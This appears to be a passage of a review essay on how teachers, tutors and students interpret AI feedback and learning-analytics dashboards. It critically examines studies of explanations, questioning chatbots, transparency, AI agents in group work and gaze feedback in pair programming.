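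Practice may work better than warnings. Clerc and colleagues report that the French pupils who had attended the two-hour chatbot workshop judged the chatbot's answers more accurately than the others, and they were no warier of good prompts. Untrained pupils lost about four points out of 20 when they replaced a good suggested prompt with their own, while trained pupils lost none. Yet trained pupils were not significantly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, so the workshop may have worked mainly by getting pupils to act on doubts they already had, for example by asking a follow-up question.

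We can't be sure that two hours of practice works and four minutes of reading does not, because the studies differ in too many other ways. The French pupils were younger, had a different task and could question the chatbot, while the Estonian students could only accept or reject a screenshot. The French study also did not assign pupils to groups at random.

Training users can improve a chatbot's advice as well as how people respond to it. Koyuturk and colleagues taught people about AI and how to write prompts, and the chatbot then repeated fewer of their wrong rankings, though some of their errors still carried over. They conclude that teaching users may not be enough and that developers need to change the systems too. This seems right, since students can't easily avoid passing on a mistake they don't know they have made.

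Better training in AI does not necessarily reduce how much students use it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI but not how much, which depended more on motivation. A university that judged an AI course by whether students used ChatGPT less often could therefore reject a course that had taught them to check ChatGPT's answers.

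Some of the Canadian software students recovered their judgement during the project. They credited a lecture and lab on working with AI, and also relaxed deadlines that gave them time to learn the technology they were using. They began to have the AI work in small steps they could test, to edit its plans before it wrote any code, and to ask it to explain its code. It is unclear how much the teaching would have achieved without the extra time, because all these habits take longer than accepting the output.

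Chatbot users can learn such habits because they can often test an answer on the spot, but a tutor cannot test a risk flag until the end of the course. A university could give tutors last year's flags together with the students' results and let them count the false alarms. A tutor who has seen that 90 of 160 flagged students passed can roughly estimate how often this year's flags will be wrong, as long as the students and model are similar.

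## Do explanations and guidance improve understanding?

A tutor who counted last year's false alarms knows roughly how often a red flag is wrong, but not which of this year's flags to doubt. Explanations and guidance are partly meant to help with this. Each form they take lets the reader check something different. In the invented examples below, a dashboard has flagged a student called Leah as likely to miss her next assignment.

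| Aid | Example | What the tutor can check | What the tutor still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation on a chart | An orange ring around a 12-day gap in Leah's activity | Whether the chart really shows a gap | Whether the gap matters |
| Statement of the data behind a prediction | "Main factors: no login for 12 days, last assignment late" | Whether these facts are right, and whether there is an innocent reason for them | How often such predictions are wrong |
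| Generated text that interprets the display | "Leah is losing motivation and would benefit from encouragement" | Whether the text agrees with the display | The basis for anything the text adds |
| Chatbot that questions the reader | "What else could explain the gap?" | The tutor's own reading | Whether the chatbot judges the answer correctly |

The statement of the data is most useful to a tutor who knows Leah. If the tutor knows that she downloaded all her course files before a field trip, for example, they can discount the gap. The generated sentence is the easiest to read, but it is also the hardest to check because nothing on the display measures motivation. None of the four explanations shows how many students with Leah's label submit on time, so the tutor would still need last year's count of false alarms.

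### Annotated charts

In *Investigating the Effect of Visualization Literacy and Guidance on Teachers' Dashboard Interpretation*, Pozdniakov, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) tested three dashboards with 23 university teachers. All three displayed data on groups of students working in Zoom breakout rooms and a shared Google document. The plainest had pie charts of speaking time, diagrams of who had talked to whom, and bars for progress in the document. Teachers switched between these views with buttons.

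The second version had titles based on questions that teachers often ask, such as "What are the groups that discuss enough?" It also used orange and red for emphasis, and had short descriptions of students' behaviour. In earlier work, some teachers who tried this version thought the descriptions and the network diagrams came from separate sources, though both showed the same data. A teacher who makes this mistake counts one piece of evidence twice. The designers therefore combined the two in the third version, which also emphasised labels more.

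Each teacher used all three dashboards, with different class data each time, and thought aloud while answering six questions, five of which had a correct answer. The teachers then took a 53-question test of visualisation literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts. The researchers used the scores to divide the teachers into a lower-scoring group of 12 and a higher-scoring group of 11.

Teachers who were better at reading charts interpreted the data in more depth. The higher-scoring group gave a developed argument with more than one possible explanation 31 times and a bare description 34 times, compared with 14 and 86 times in the lower-scoring group. The guided dashboards did not lead to deeper interpretations, but the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high with the second dashboard as with the plain one (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.52). Skill with charts made no significant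 difference to whether teachers answered correctly.

Pozdniakov and colleagues conclude that too much guidance can be detrimental, because the third dashboard had no significant advantage over the plain one. However, its odds ratio was 1.8 (0.99 to 3.32), almost the same as the second dashboard's. The published p-value of 0.55 does not fit this interval and is probably a misprint for about 0.055. Teachers were also fastest with the third dashboard, averaging 55 seconds per task, compared with 63 for the second and 74 for the plain one (the paper gives no unit, but seconds seem likely). Similar accuracy in less time would help a teacher who has to watch several breakout rooms at once.

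The guided dashboards may also have done better for reasons other than guidance. They used some different charts, and the designers had based them on interviews with 15 teachers. One participant complained that a pie chart made it impossible to count the students, which is a problem with the choice of chart.

The results on depth also need careful interpretation, because the statistical method measured depth along a line chosen to separate the two skill groups as far as possible. This favours finding a difference between those groups and could miss other changes that guidance produced. In 2019, van Leeuwen and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which guidance was related to how teachers interpreted the data but not to whether they completed tasks correctly.

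Depth and accuracy of interpretation are different. A teacher can think of three explanations for a pattern that isn't there, or correctly identify the quietest group without wondering why it is quiet. Annotations seem better suited to helping teachers find the right part of the chart than to helping them explain what it shows.

### Written reasons and highlighted words

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of explaining AI advice in their experiment on judging tutors' praise. The advice appeared as a label alone, or as a label with a written reason, with highlighting on the words that met the standard for effective praise, or with both. Highlighting comes closest to showing which words led to the label, but the researchers had asked GPT-4 to produce both the reasons and the highlighting, so neither directly recorded how it had reached its answer.

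The table combines the published averages for tutors and non-tutors.

| Display | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Correct overall | Time per remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 71% | 17% | 72% | 6 seconds |
| Label and written reason | 77% | 14% | 74% | 11 seconds |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% | 12 seconds |
| Label, reason and highlighting | 78% | 12% | 75% | 12 seconds |

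Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and reduced under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both nearly doubled the time people took.

The slightly higher accuracy with written reasons depended on how often the AI was right. In a round of 20 remarks, 16 of which the AI judged correctly, reasons prevented about half an error on average and caused about a quarter of an error. If the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made people less accurate. An explanation that improved understanding should instead help people accept more good advice and less bad advice.

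Highlighting may have failed partly because of the kind of mistakes the AI made. In three of its four mistakes per round, it classified effective praise as ineffective. If it missed the effective words, it probably didn't highlight them either. The reader would then have had to notice a missing highlight, which is harder than noticing a misplaced one.

### Generated text about a dashboard

Language models can also explain the dashboard itself. In a study by Deriyeva and Paassen, 12 educators each saw a sketch of a dashboard without explanations, with explanations by human teachers, and with explanations by a language model. They preferred the language model's texts to the teachers' by large margins, 0.95 standard deviations for advice on what to do next and 1.34 for explanations of skill estimates. Yet their ratings of how well they understood what the system was supposed to do hardly differed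 between the three versions.

Educators' preferences help rule out texts they would not want students to see. They don't show that learners understand the texts, because educators already know the subject and are experienced in interpreting students' results. Deriyeva and Paassen describe the generated texts as more extensive and detailed, which may have appealed to the educators but could put off a learner who wants to know what to do next.

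A text can also be clear but wrong. A learner might give the highest clarity rating to a text that wrongly told her a skill estimate of 71% meant she had mastered 71% of the topic. No one would discover her misunderstanding unless they asked her what the number meant.

Some systems reduce the risk of wrong figures by doing the calculations before a language model writes anything. *StoryLensEdu* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns students' practice records into an illustrated story about their learning. An algorithm calculates how many exercises a student has done on each learning objective, how long they took and how many were correct. It then selects the three most notable patterns, and language models explain them, add suggestions and write the story. This should keep the figures accurate, but the interpretation still needs checking. If a student's accuracy fell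 because the exercises got harder, for example, a story about overcoming a setback would mislead her.

*When learning analytics dashboard is explainable* tested explanations in an experiment with 39 university students who were not native English speakers. They worked with a chatbot to write an abstract for a research paper on music education. A language model scored their progress, their finished abstract and their questions to the chatbot on a dashboard they could all see. A randomly chosen 22 could also click on a score to read the model's reasoning and suggestions, and ask it follow-up questions.

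The explanations made no significant difference to the abstracts, which averaged 15.7 points out of 21 with explanations and 14.9 without. But students with explanations averaged 90% on a ten-question test about writing abstracts, compared with 82% for those without, a statistically significant difference of less than one question. The paper reports no test before the task, so the groups may have differed from the start. It also can't show whether the reasoning, the suggestions or the follow-up questions helped.

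This test measured knowledge of abstracts, not of the dashboard. An explanation of why an abstract scored badly on its research question also teaches students what an abstract should contain. Students could learn this without finding out how often the scores were wrong. That would be useful in a writing course, but it wouldn't help students decide when to ignore a score.

### Chatbots that question the reader

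A chatbot can make readers interpret a display themselves instead of doing it for them. Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students' Comprehension*, tested this in a randomised trial with 117 students with healthcare backgrounds. The students looked at three displays about two nurses in a simulated hospital ward. A bar chart showed how the nurses had spent their time, a network showed who had talked to whom, and a map combined their positions, speech and heart rates.

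The trial compared three kinds of help. One group of 36 students had charts with explanatory titles, highlighting and annotations. Another 41 had a chatbot that answered their questions. The remaining 40 had a chatbot that asked them questions written by educators and researchers, and gave feedback on their answers. For example, it could ask what the thickness of a line in the network meant, then ask about the line's direction once the student understood.

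Everyone completed three rounds, each with new data, and had help only in the second. In each round, they wrote a short analysis and then answered six multiple-choice questions about the charts. They answered these questions without the chatbot even in the second round. The table shows the median scores out of six.

| Help in the second round | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
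| Annotated charts | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chatbot that answered questions | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chatbot that asked questions | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The groups did not differ significantly in the second round, but in the third, students who had used the questioning chatbot did significantly better than both other groups. Because the chatbot was no longer there to help, this suggests that students had learned something about reading these charts that they could apply to new data.

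The general rise in scores is weaker evidence, because no group went without help throughout. Students saw the same types of chart and question in every round, so they may have improved through practice. Scores hardly changed overall between the second and third rounds, and Yan and colleagues argue from this that practice had little effect. But people often improve most the first time they repeat a task, so practice may still have raised scores between the first and second rounds.

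The questioning chatbot may have worked partly because students used it. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatting with a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, report on 81 students who appear to be the two chatbot groups from this trial, since the group sizes and test results match. Their analysis of the conversations excluded students who had said little or nothing to the chatbot, which removed 14 of the 41 with the answering chatbot but none of the 40 with the questioning one. About a third of the students with the answering chatbot therefore got little or no help from it. The questioning chatbot also gave students practice at answering questions about charts, which the test required.

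Jin and colleagues also examined whether students who knew more about generative AI benefited more. They estimated each student's improvement between the first two rounds from their first-round score (B) and their score on a 20-question test of AI literacy (L):

- Answering chatbot: improvement = 2.16 − 0.36B + 0.19L − 0.05BL
- Questioning chatbot: improvement = 3.52 − 0.88B + 0.08L

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI literacy mattered more with the answering chatbot than with the questioning one, because each extra point of AI literacy was worth 0.19 points with the first and 0.08 with the second. But the 0.19 applies only to a student who scored zero in the first round. With the answering chatbot, an extra point of AI literacy was worth 0.14 points for a student who scored 1, and 0.19 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.04 points for a student with the median score of 3, half as much as with the questioning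 chatbot. A chatbot that asks questions may therefore reduce the advantage of AI literacy among students who find charts very difficult, but these figures don't show that it does so for the typical student.

In the third round, after the help was removed, students with higher visualisation literacy scored higher, whichever kind of help they had received. This relationship was less clear while they had help. Yan and colleagues found no sign that any of the three kinds of help was especially useful to weaker chart readers, although the trial may have been too small to detect such a difference.

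All the students were reading about strangers, with no marks or goals of their own involved, unlike a student who has just learned her rank in the class. The questions also tested only whether they could read and compare what the charts showed. The writing task, for instance, asked them to use a map of nurses' heart rates to discuss the nurses' stress levels. A student could answer every question about the map correctly without considering that a nurse's heart might beat faster from hurrying between beds rather than from stress.

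### Does transparency produce understanding?

Explanations are one way to make a system transparent. Another is to let users build the displays themselves, so that they see every choice behind the result. *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics* (Joarder and Chatti, 2026) tested this approach with 13 students and two teachers who already knew something about data analysis and charts. Participants used an editor to choose the data, analysis method and chart type. One task was to create an indicator of how often students had opened the learning materials.

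Most participants found the editor transparent and trustworthy. One trusted the result because they had selected all the inputs, saying, "I know the output is correct, with no external influence." This participant knew how the editor had counted the records, but not how the learning platform had collected them. If the platform failed to log materials that students opened on their phones, the chart would be wrong even if someone had built it carefully. Another participant saw this problem and said that trust depended on "the dataset and the credibility of the sources". A third said they trusted the application partly because it had not frozen, which has little to do with whether its charts were right.

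Joarder and Chatti distinguish between data transparency, which covers what data a system collects and how, and process transparency, which covers how it turns the data into an indicator. The editor offered more process transparency than data transparency. Joarder and Chatti also distinguish what a system discloses from how transparent it seems to users, and acknowledge that participants could find the editor highly transparent even though it disclosed only part of this information.

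They nevertheless recommend that researchers focus on how transparent users think a system is. This helps researchers find out whether people will accept a system, but not whether they understand it. Someone who wrongly believes they understand an indicator may be especially likely to trust it when it is wrong, and would still count as a success in a survey of perceived transparency.

More disclosure isn't always better. Despite their experience with data, many participants struggled with the step of choosing a method of analysis because it used technical terms such as "group by columns". Joarder and Chatti also cite research in which too much detail about a system confused people and could reduce their trust. The Dutch students gave such explanations middling ratings, so users may not look at the details at all.

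People may also understand an explanation and still not recognise a wrong output. Chen and colleagues did not test what participants understood about the AI, so it is unclear whether the written reasons failed to improve their understanding or improved it without helping them judge the advice.

A better test would measure both. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of tutors to see the main factors behind each risk flag, and show the rest only the flags. They could then ask all the tutors what would happen to Leah's flag if she downloaded her files and studied offline for two weeks. Next, the tutors could review past flags, some caused by known gaps in the records, and say which they would question. If the explanations worked, tutors who had seen the factors would predict the system's behaviour better and question more of the faulty flags, without questioning more of the sound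 ones.

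## What happens when a group uses AI feedback together?

Students who get AI feedback on their joint work have to decide together what it means, whereas a tutor can interpret a risk flag alone. Each student may read the feedback differently.

### Group awareness tools

The earliest displays for groups offered little interpretation. A group awareness tool shows members information about each other, such as how much each has written or how well each understands the topic, and members decide what it means. According to Janssen and Bodemer (2013), groups might need such a tool because members have to coordinate both the task and their dealings with each other, for example by keeping to one topic and checking that new information fits what the others think. If they divide up the work, they can easily lose track of each other.

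*Visualization of participation* (2007) tested the Participation Tool, which showed how much each member of a group had contributed to its online discussion. Jeroen Janssen and colleagues expected students with the tool to participate more, participate more equally, and perform better. Fifty-two students had the tool, and a comparison group of only 17 did not.

In a summary of this and related experiments, Janssen reports that students used the displays to coordinate. They paid more attention to how the group was functioning, for instance, and participated more equally. But the displays had limited effects on group performance and individual achievement. In Janssen's thesis, *Using visualizations to support collaboration and coordination during computer-supported collaborative learning*, groups wrote better essays with two of the three displays, but not with the third, the Participation Tool.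 This is not very surprising, because a student who sees that a teammate has written 40 messages still doesn't know what the essay lacks.

A later study, *Group awareness tools*, recorded how often and for how long 107 secondary school students displayed the Participation Tool. How long they displayed it mattered, so comparing students with and without access could hide differences in use. Self-selection is a problem here too, since students who keep the tool open may already care more about the group's work.

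### One display, several readings

Suppose four students are writing a report together. A display shows that Priya has written 50% of the group's messages, Tom 25%, Aisha 20% and Luca 5%.

| Member | Reading of the chart | Response if nobody discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | "I'm doing most of the work" | Writes less and waits for the others |
| Tom | "Priya isn't letting anyone else speak" | Argues with her more |
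| Aisha | "We're on schedule, so this is fine" | Changes nothing |
| Luca | "It ignores the two pages I drafted offline" | Posts short comments to raise his share |

All four have read the percentages correctly. The next chart may look more equal because Priya has gone quiet and Luca keeps posting "I agree", although the report is no better. To act together, the students would have to say what they noticed, compare their explanations and agree on a change. Once the others know about Luca's two pages, for example, they might decide he should keep drafting and Priya should send him her notes. A single reader does the same sensemaking silently, but it is harder in a group because any explanation of an unequal chart can sound like an accusation.

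A group can discuss AI feedback and still misread it, since a confident majority may be wrong. In *Supporting Controversial CSCL Discussions with Augmented Group Awareness Tools*, Buder and Bodemer (2008) set up online physics discussions in which one member had the correct view and the majority favoured a plausible but incorrect one. The results supported their expectation that the majority would dominate unless a tool made the minority member's contributions stand out.

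Language models can interpret a group's discussion, whereas older tools could only count messages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design of GenAI-Based Systems to Support Socially Shared Metacognition*, suggest that a model could assess whether members build on each other's ideas or talk past each other. They worry that groups would treat such assessments as final and stop questioning them.

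One proposed chart shows the group's own ratings of its knowledge as the main shape, with the AI's assessment as background shading. Where the two disagree, members can see quotations from their discussion and a score for the AI's confidence. They then decide whether they overrated themselves or the AI missed something. This gives the group something specific to discuss, but nobody has yet tested whether groups would discuss it or just accept the AI's assessment.

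### The trigger model and the smoothie experiment

When a display is always visible, the group itself still has to notice when something has gone wrong. Järvelä and colleagues propose that AI could help groups notice this. Their 2023 model starts with a trigger, an event or difficulty that requires the group to regulate its work, such as a misunderstanding or a quarrel.

The system has three basic functions, which Järvelä and colleagues take from Molenaar's work. It detects signals of the trigger in data such as speech, gaze or heart rate. It then diagnoses the group's response from patterns in what members say and do. Finally, it acts, for example by suggesting that the group review its plan. Meanwhile, the members also respond themselves, and both they and the system can observe whether the work improves. Järvelä and colleagues add a learning function, through which the system should adjust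 its help so that members get better at regulating their own work.

In an experiment used to illustrate the approach, 82 high school students worked in groups of three to design a healthy smoothie. The researchers deliberately interrupted some groups. In the cognitive trigger, a customer told the group about an allergy to latex protein and dairy products, so the group had to reconsider its recipe. In the emotional trigger, an angry customer pressured the students to hurry. Cameras and microphones recorded the students throughout, and sensors measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with physical arousal.

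Software that classifies facial expressions detected noticeably more negative emotion after the first and second emotional triggers. One student's skin conductance rose slightly after the cognitive trigger and sharply after the first emotional one. Software also transcribed 6,111 utterances from the conversations, and its transcripts were about 81% similar to versions the researchers corrected.

These examples show that software can pick up signs of a disturbance, but the researchers had staged the disturbances and knew when to look. In a classroom, a system would have to infer the cause from the signs, and a rise in skin conductance might come from an angry customer or a good joke. Positive and surprised expressions in the experiment were also ambiguous. They increased towards the end of the task, and Järvelä and colleagues suggest that the students may have been pleased with their smoothies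 and had been waiting for the time to run out. A teacher would need to respond differently to a group that is proud of its work than to one that is glad to leave.

The experiment also did not test the last part of the model, because the software did not tell the groups what it had detected. The results therefore can't show whether groups would benefit from knowing. A message such as "Your group seems tense" might help three students talk about the tension, or it might annoy them just as they were resolving it themselves.

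### Groups with and without an AI agent

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation*, tested an AI that took part in the discussion. They randomly assigned 71 university students to work with or without it, then formed 23 groups of three and one pair. Each group discussed a case of academic misconduct and planned a shopping trip under several constraints.

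The AI, which used GPT-4o mini, asked members to explain their reasoning, give examples or consider exceptions, but did not supply answers. It also summarised the discussion, invited quieter members to speak and asked how the group wanted to proceed.

Two coders divided the students' conversations into episodes, each about one issue of regulation, such as what to do about a lack of time. They classified each episode as shared regulation, co-regulation (one member guiding another) or a mix of both. Without AI, an average of 94% of a group's episodes were purely shared, 6% were mixed and none were purely co-regulation. With AI, 8% were purely shared, 85% were mixed and 7% were purely co-regulation.

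Some shared regulation still took place in 93% of the episodes with AI (8% plus 85%), compared with all of the episodes without it. The main change was that members also guided each other individually. The table shows how often particular forms of regulation appeared in an episode, and one episode could contain several.

| Form of regulation | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a strategy together | 82% | 83% |
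| Agreeing together to change course | 78% | 82% |
| Discussing the group's obstacles together | 39% | 28% |
| Managing the group's emotions together | 13% | 84% |
| Directing another member's strategy | 6% | 81% |
| Supporting another member's emotions | 0% | 84% |
| Noticing another member's obstacle | 18% | 31% |

Groups with AI negotiated strategies and agreed on changes about as often as groups without it. They discussed their obstacles somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report a significant increase in noticing another member's obstacle. But the published averages and standard deviations give a t statistic of at most about 1.5, not the reported 2.2, so this increase could easily be due to chance.

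With only 24 groups, the experiment cannot show how widely the result applies. Most of the students were Asian, many used English as a second language, and they communicated only by text. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a change from 94% to 8%. The more serious doubts are about what caused the change and how the coders measured it.

The AI's prompts may have encouraged individual guidance. One example thanked "Jack" by name and asked whether anyone else wanted to share a view. Members may copy this style, thanking, reassuring and directing each other by name. Zhang and colleagues left the AI's messages out of the analysis, but they could not remove the effect of those messages on what students wrote next. The AI may also have done some of the group's shared regulation, such as summarising the discussion, so that members no longer needed to. The experiment had no group that received the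 same prompts from a person or a simple timer. It therefore tests the combined effect of AI and facilitation, and the results may not apply to a group that uses an ordinary chatbot to look things up.

The two conditions also used different platforms. *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that only the groups without AI used Microsoft Teams.

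The coding also appears inconsistent. Noticing another member's obstacle counts as co-regulation, and the coders recorded it in 18% of episodes without AI, yet they recorded co-regulation of any kind in only 6% of those episodes. With consistent coding, at most 82% of the episodes without AI could have been purely shared. That is still far above the 8% with AI, but the discrepancy suggests that the categories were less clear-cut than the high agreement between the coders implies.

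The paper does not report whether the coders knew which groups had used AI. Even without seeing the AI's messages, they might have guessed from students' replies to the AI. If both coders expected AI to change how group members guided each other, this could have biased their judgements in the same way without lowering their agreement.

The coding of individual messages adds to this doubt. The coders also labelled each message by purpose, such as planning, reasoning, or regulating the group's emotions, and Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference between the conditions in any category. It is hard to see how members could support each other's emotions in 84% of episodes with AI and in none without it, while the share of messages that regulated emotions was about the same in both conditions.

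Longer episodes could explain part of this, because a single remark to one person is enough to turn a shared episode into a mixed one. But if each message were as likely to contain such a remark with AI as without it, the episodes with AI would have to be about 40 times as long to account for the whole change. It would be worth having new coders classify the episodes without knowing the condition or seeing any reference to the AI.

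Zhang and Lin report that groups performed about equally well with and without AI, so any change in regulation made no measurable difference to results. Among the groups with AI, only high-performing teams consistently responded to obstacles by planning and then monitoring their progress. This may have improved their performance, or it may simply be something that able groups do, and there were too few groups to say much about it.

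### Other agents for group regulation

An earlier agent had less visible effects. *MAI* (Edwards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a speech agent that follows rules about when to prompt a group to think about its own learning. According to *Human-AI collaboration* (Downes, 2024), a commentary on an early version, people behind the scenes simulated the agent while 52 trainee teachers worked with it. The researchers found their design principles somewhat effective but insufficient in real settings. The same team published a larger study of the idea in 2025.

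The rules for when the agent should speak and what it should say seem more likely to be the main reason for the disappointing result than unreliable speech recognition, because people played the part of the agent. Downes notes the researchers' conclusion that designers also need to draw on research on human-computer interaction. A prompt that is well timed according to a theory of regulation may still interrupt someone mid-sentence.

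Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Edwards and colleagues had looked for improved regulation in linguistic alignment, which is how similar members' language becomes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this measure misses much of how groups regulate their work, so it could have missed an effect. This criticism is reasonable, because members can agree on a plan in quite different words. But detecting a change in regulation does not show that regulation improved, and Zhang and colleagues' own groups did not perform better with AI either. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Edwards and colleagues found little sign of improved regulation, while Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern of regulation with no gain in performance.

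A study in a Chinese primary school had more encouraging results. In *MIRACLE*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared two classes of 10- and 11-year-olds who spent two hours designing a gift in groups of four to six. One class, with 42 pupils, used a system built to support regulation. Pupils sent their questions to a "Boss Agent", which passed them to other agents for planning, monitoring, reflection or subject knowledge. A separate agent checked for triggers, such as inactivity or signs of frustration, and flashed a lightbulb on the screen when it had a message. The other class, with 48 pupils, used a general chatbot based on the same language model.

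In a questionnaire before and after the project, the first class's score for shared planning rose by 1.95 points, while the second's fell by 1.56. For monitoring, the first class's score rose by 3.95 and the second's fell by 0.31. The differences between the classes were statistically significant for planning and monitoring, but not for reflection or emotion. The first class's designs also scored higher, with a median of 7.5 compared with 5.5.

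Nearly half of the difference in planning came from the decline in the class with the general chatbot, which is a reason for caution. Each condition had only one class, so a more united class or a better lesson could explain the results. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the platform. The agents could supply ideas as well as help with regulation, so a better gift design does not show that pupils planned it better.

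The interviews suggest how the system changed the pupils' work. One pupil recalled the agent saying that "our progress wasn't particularly good", after which the group followed its suggestions and things improved, although the agent had done the monitoring. Another said that some members did nothing until they saw the lightbulb, and then started to cooperate. Pupils may find a visible signal easier to accept than a classmate's complaint. They may also cooperate because they feel watched, in which case they might stop once the signal is gone.

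### Feedback to programming pairs

Two people are enough for shared regulation, and a pair at two screens is easier to measure than a noisy group. Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?*, tracked the eyes of pairs looking for errors in a program. The system measured how closely the partners' gaze and mental effort were synchronized.

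The first measure, joint visual attention, is how much partners look at the same parts of the code. The system divides the code into blocks and counts how often each partner looks at each block over 30 seconds. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two partners' counts for block i, the score is

Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

Suppose one partner looks at the first block 20 times and the second block 10 times, while the other looks at them 10 and 20 times. The score is (200 + 200) / (√500 × √500) = 0.8. If they look at no blocks in common, the score is 0.

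Joint mental effort is how similar the partners' levels of effort are, which the system estimates from rapid changes in their pupil size. Both measures record whether partners are doing similar things but not whether those things are useful, so two people who are equally lost in the same ten lines could score highly on both.

Golrang and Sharma randomly formed 120 pairs, with 30 in each of four conditions:

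- Pairs in the control condition had no feedback.
- Pairs with attention feedback could see which lines their partner was looking at when joint attention was low, and also got prompts to talk.
- Pairs with effort feedback got hints about the errors in the code.
- Pairs with combined feedback had all of these.

In Golrang and Sharma's study, pairs debugging code fixed the fewest errors without feedback, more with attention feedback, more again with effort feedback, and the most with both. They also finished faster in the same order. Golrang and Sharma conclude that feedback on attention and effort improves shared regulation, but this is hard to judge because the effort feedback consisted only of hints that directed pairs to the relevant part of the code and explained the problem. Its advantage could therefore come entirely from showing students where to look. In the combined condition, the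 better-performing pairs received more hints than the others, which fits this explanation.

The size of the effects is another reason for doubt. The published statistics imply that attention feedback improved error-fixing by about 2.1 standard deviations, effort feedback by 4.0 and combined feedback by 6.3. Even the smallest is close to the implausibly large effect that Afzaal and colleagues reported for a dashboard. A hint that nearly gives away the answer could more plausibly produce an effect of this size than better teamwork could.

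The figures for how far pairs acted on feedback are also odd. Golrang and Sharma defined this as changes to the code between one piece of feedback and the next, yet the control pairs, who received no feedback, scored highest. Golrang and Sharma suggest that well-supported pairs needed fewer corrections, but this does not explain how the control pairs could have a score at all.

In a further experiment, 26 pairs each worked once without feedback and once with a system that predicted their attention and effort 30 seconds ahead, so that it could intervene before a problem developed. Pairs again fixed more errors in less time with feedback. This time the best pairs mostly received no intervention, so hints are unlikely to explain all of their success. But the system's most frequent intervention was switching on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit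 of predicting problems from the benefit of AI-written code.

The companion paper, *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (Golrang and Sharma, 2026), reports on the same pairs and 36 others who worked without support. Among the pairs without support, the more successful half had more joint attention and joint effort. Both measures also rose when pairs received feedback. That rise may just show that the pairs followed the display, rather than that they regulated their work better, because seeing where a partner is looking draws the eyes there and a hint sends both partners to the same lines.

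In successful pairs, changes in joint effort helped predict later changes in joint attention, which Golrang and Sharma interpret as effort driving attention. But among pairs who received only attention feedback, the order was reversed in 26 of 30, and these pairs still fixed more errors than those without feedback. Feedback can therefore help even when effort doesn't come first.

The system also treats a sensible division of work as a problem. Golrang and Sharma recognise that good pairs sometimes look at different parts of the code, and they describe low joint attention with high joint effort as productive. Yet the prediction system responds to this combination by showing each partner where the other is looking. Two programmers who have agreed to search separate functions would see a coloured bar they did not need. Pairs could block the feedback at any time, but none did. They may have found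 it useful, or they may have left it on because people in laboratory studies tend to accept the setup they are given.

### Is a shift towards co-regulation a loss?

If Zhang and colleagues are right that AI leads members to guide each other more, there are good reasons for concern. A group that always waits for an AI prompt such as "How would you like to move forward from here?" may come to rely on the AI for monitoring, just as a single learner can. Järvelä and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their model. Members could also depend on each other too much. They directed another member's strategy in 81% of episodes with AI, and if the same person did most of the directing, the others may have learned mainly to follow.

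But purely shared regulation is not always better. Members can calmly negotiate and all agree on a bad plan. In Buder and Bodemer's discussions, one person needed to change the others' minds, and a tool that helped that person speak up was useful. Individual guidance can also prepare members for shared regulation. Zhang and colleagues describe co-regulation as a bridge to it, since someone who has never checked a group's progress may need to see a teammate do so first. In their experiment, members without AI never supported another member's emotions individually, and that pattern is not worth preserving.

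There is little evidence so far that the shift is a loss, because groups still often negotiated together and their performance did not fall. It is also unproven that mixed regulation later becomes shared, since two short tasks can't show this. Researchers would need to remove the agent after several weeks and see whether the group still checks its progress. Zhang and Lin plan a study with three levels of AI support, but all three keep some form of AI available during the work.

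It also matters who guides whom. If Jack suggests a strategy to Lily in one episode and she corrects his plan in the next, both are practising regulation. If Jack reads every AI message and tells the other two what to do, only he is practising it. Zhang and colleagues' averages would look the same for both groups.

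## Who answers for understanding an output and acting on it?

If Jack reads the AI's messages to his group and passes on a bad suggestion, the teammates who went along with it, the teacher who chose the software and the company that built it also contributed to the result. Separating responsibility, accountability and liability helps to work out what each of them, including Jack, should answer for.

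### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People are responsible for a task if it is their job to do it. They are accountable if they have to explain and justify their actions to someone else. With a model output, that means explaining how they understood it and how they acted on it. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can impose a penalty on them, such as damages or a fine.

For example, Leah's tutor may be responsible for checking risk flags every week, and accountable to the head of the course for dismissing Leah's. If the university used the flag unlawfully, it would usually be liable, because the tutor was acting as its employee.

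People can be responsible for acting on an output without being accountable to anyone for what they do with it. Tutors at the Open University were free to ignore its dashboard, and a tutor with that freedom may never have to explain how they read a prediction. Wisconsin kept no systematic record of what schools did with its dropout scores, so it was poorly placed to ask schools to account for how they used them.

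The table shows what Leah's tutor might say if someone asked about her flag.

| Question | A good answer | What the tutor needs in order to give it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output measure? | "It estimates whether she will submit her next assignment, mostly from logins and earlier submissions." | A description of the prediction and its data |
| How could it be wrong? | "It can't see offline work, and about half of last year's flags were false." | Last year's flags and results |
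| Why did you follow or reject it? | "She had downloaded her files before a field trip, so I waited a week." | Knowledge of Leah, and permission to override the flag |

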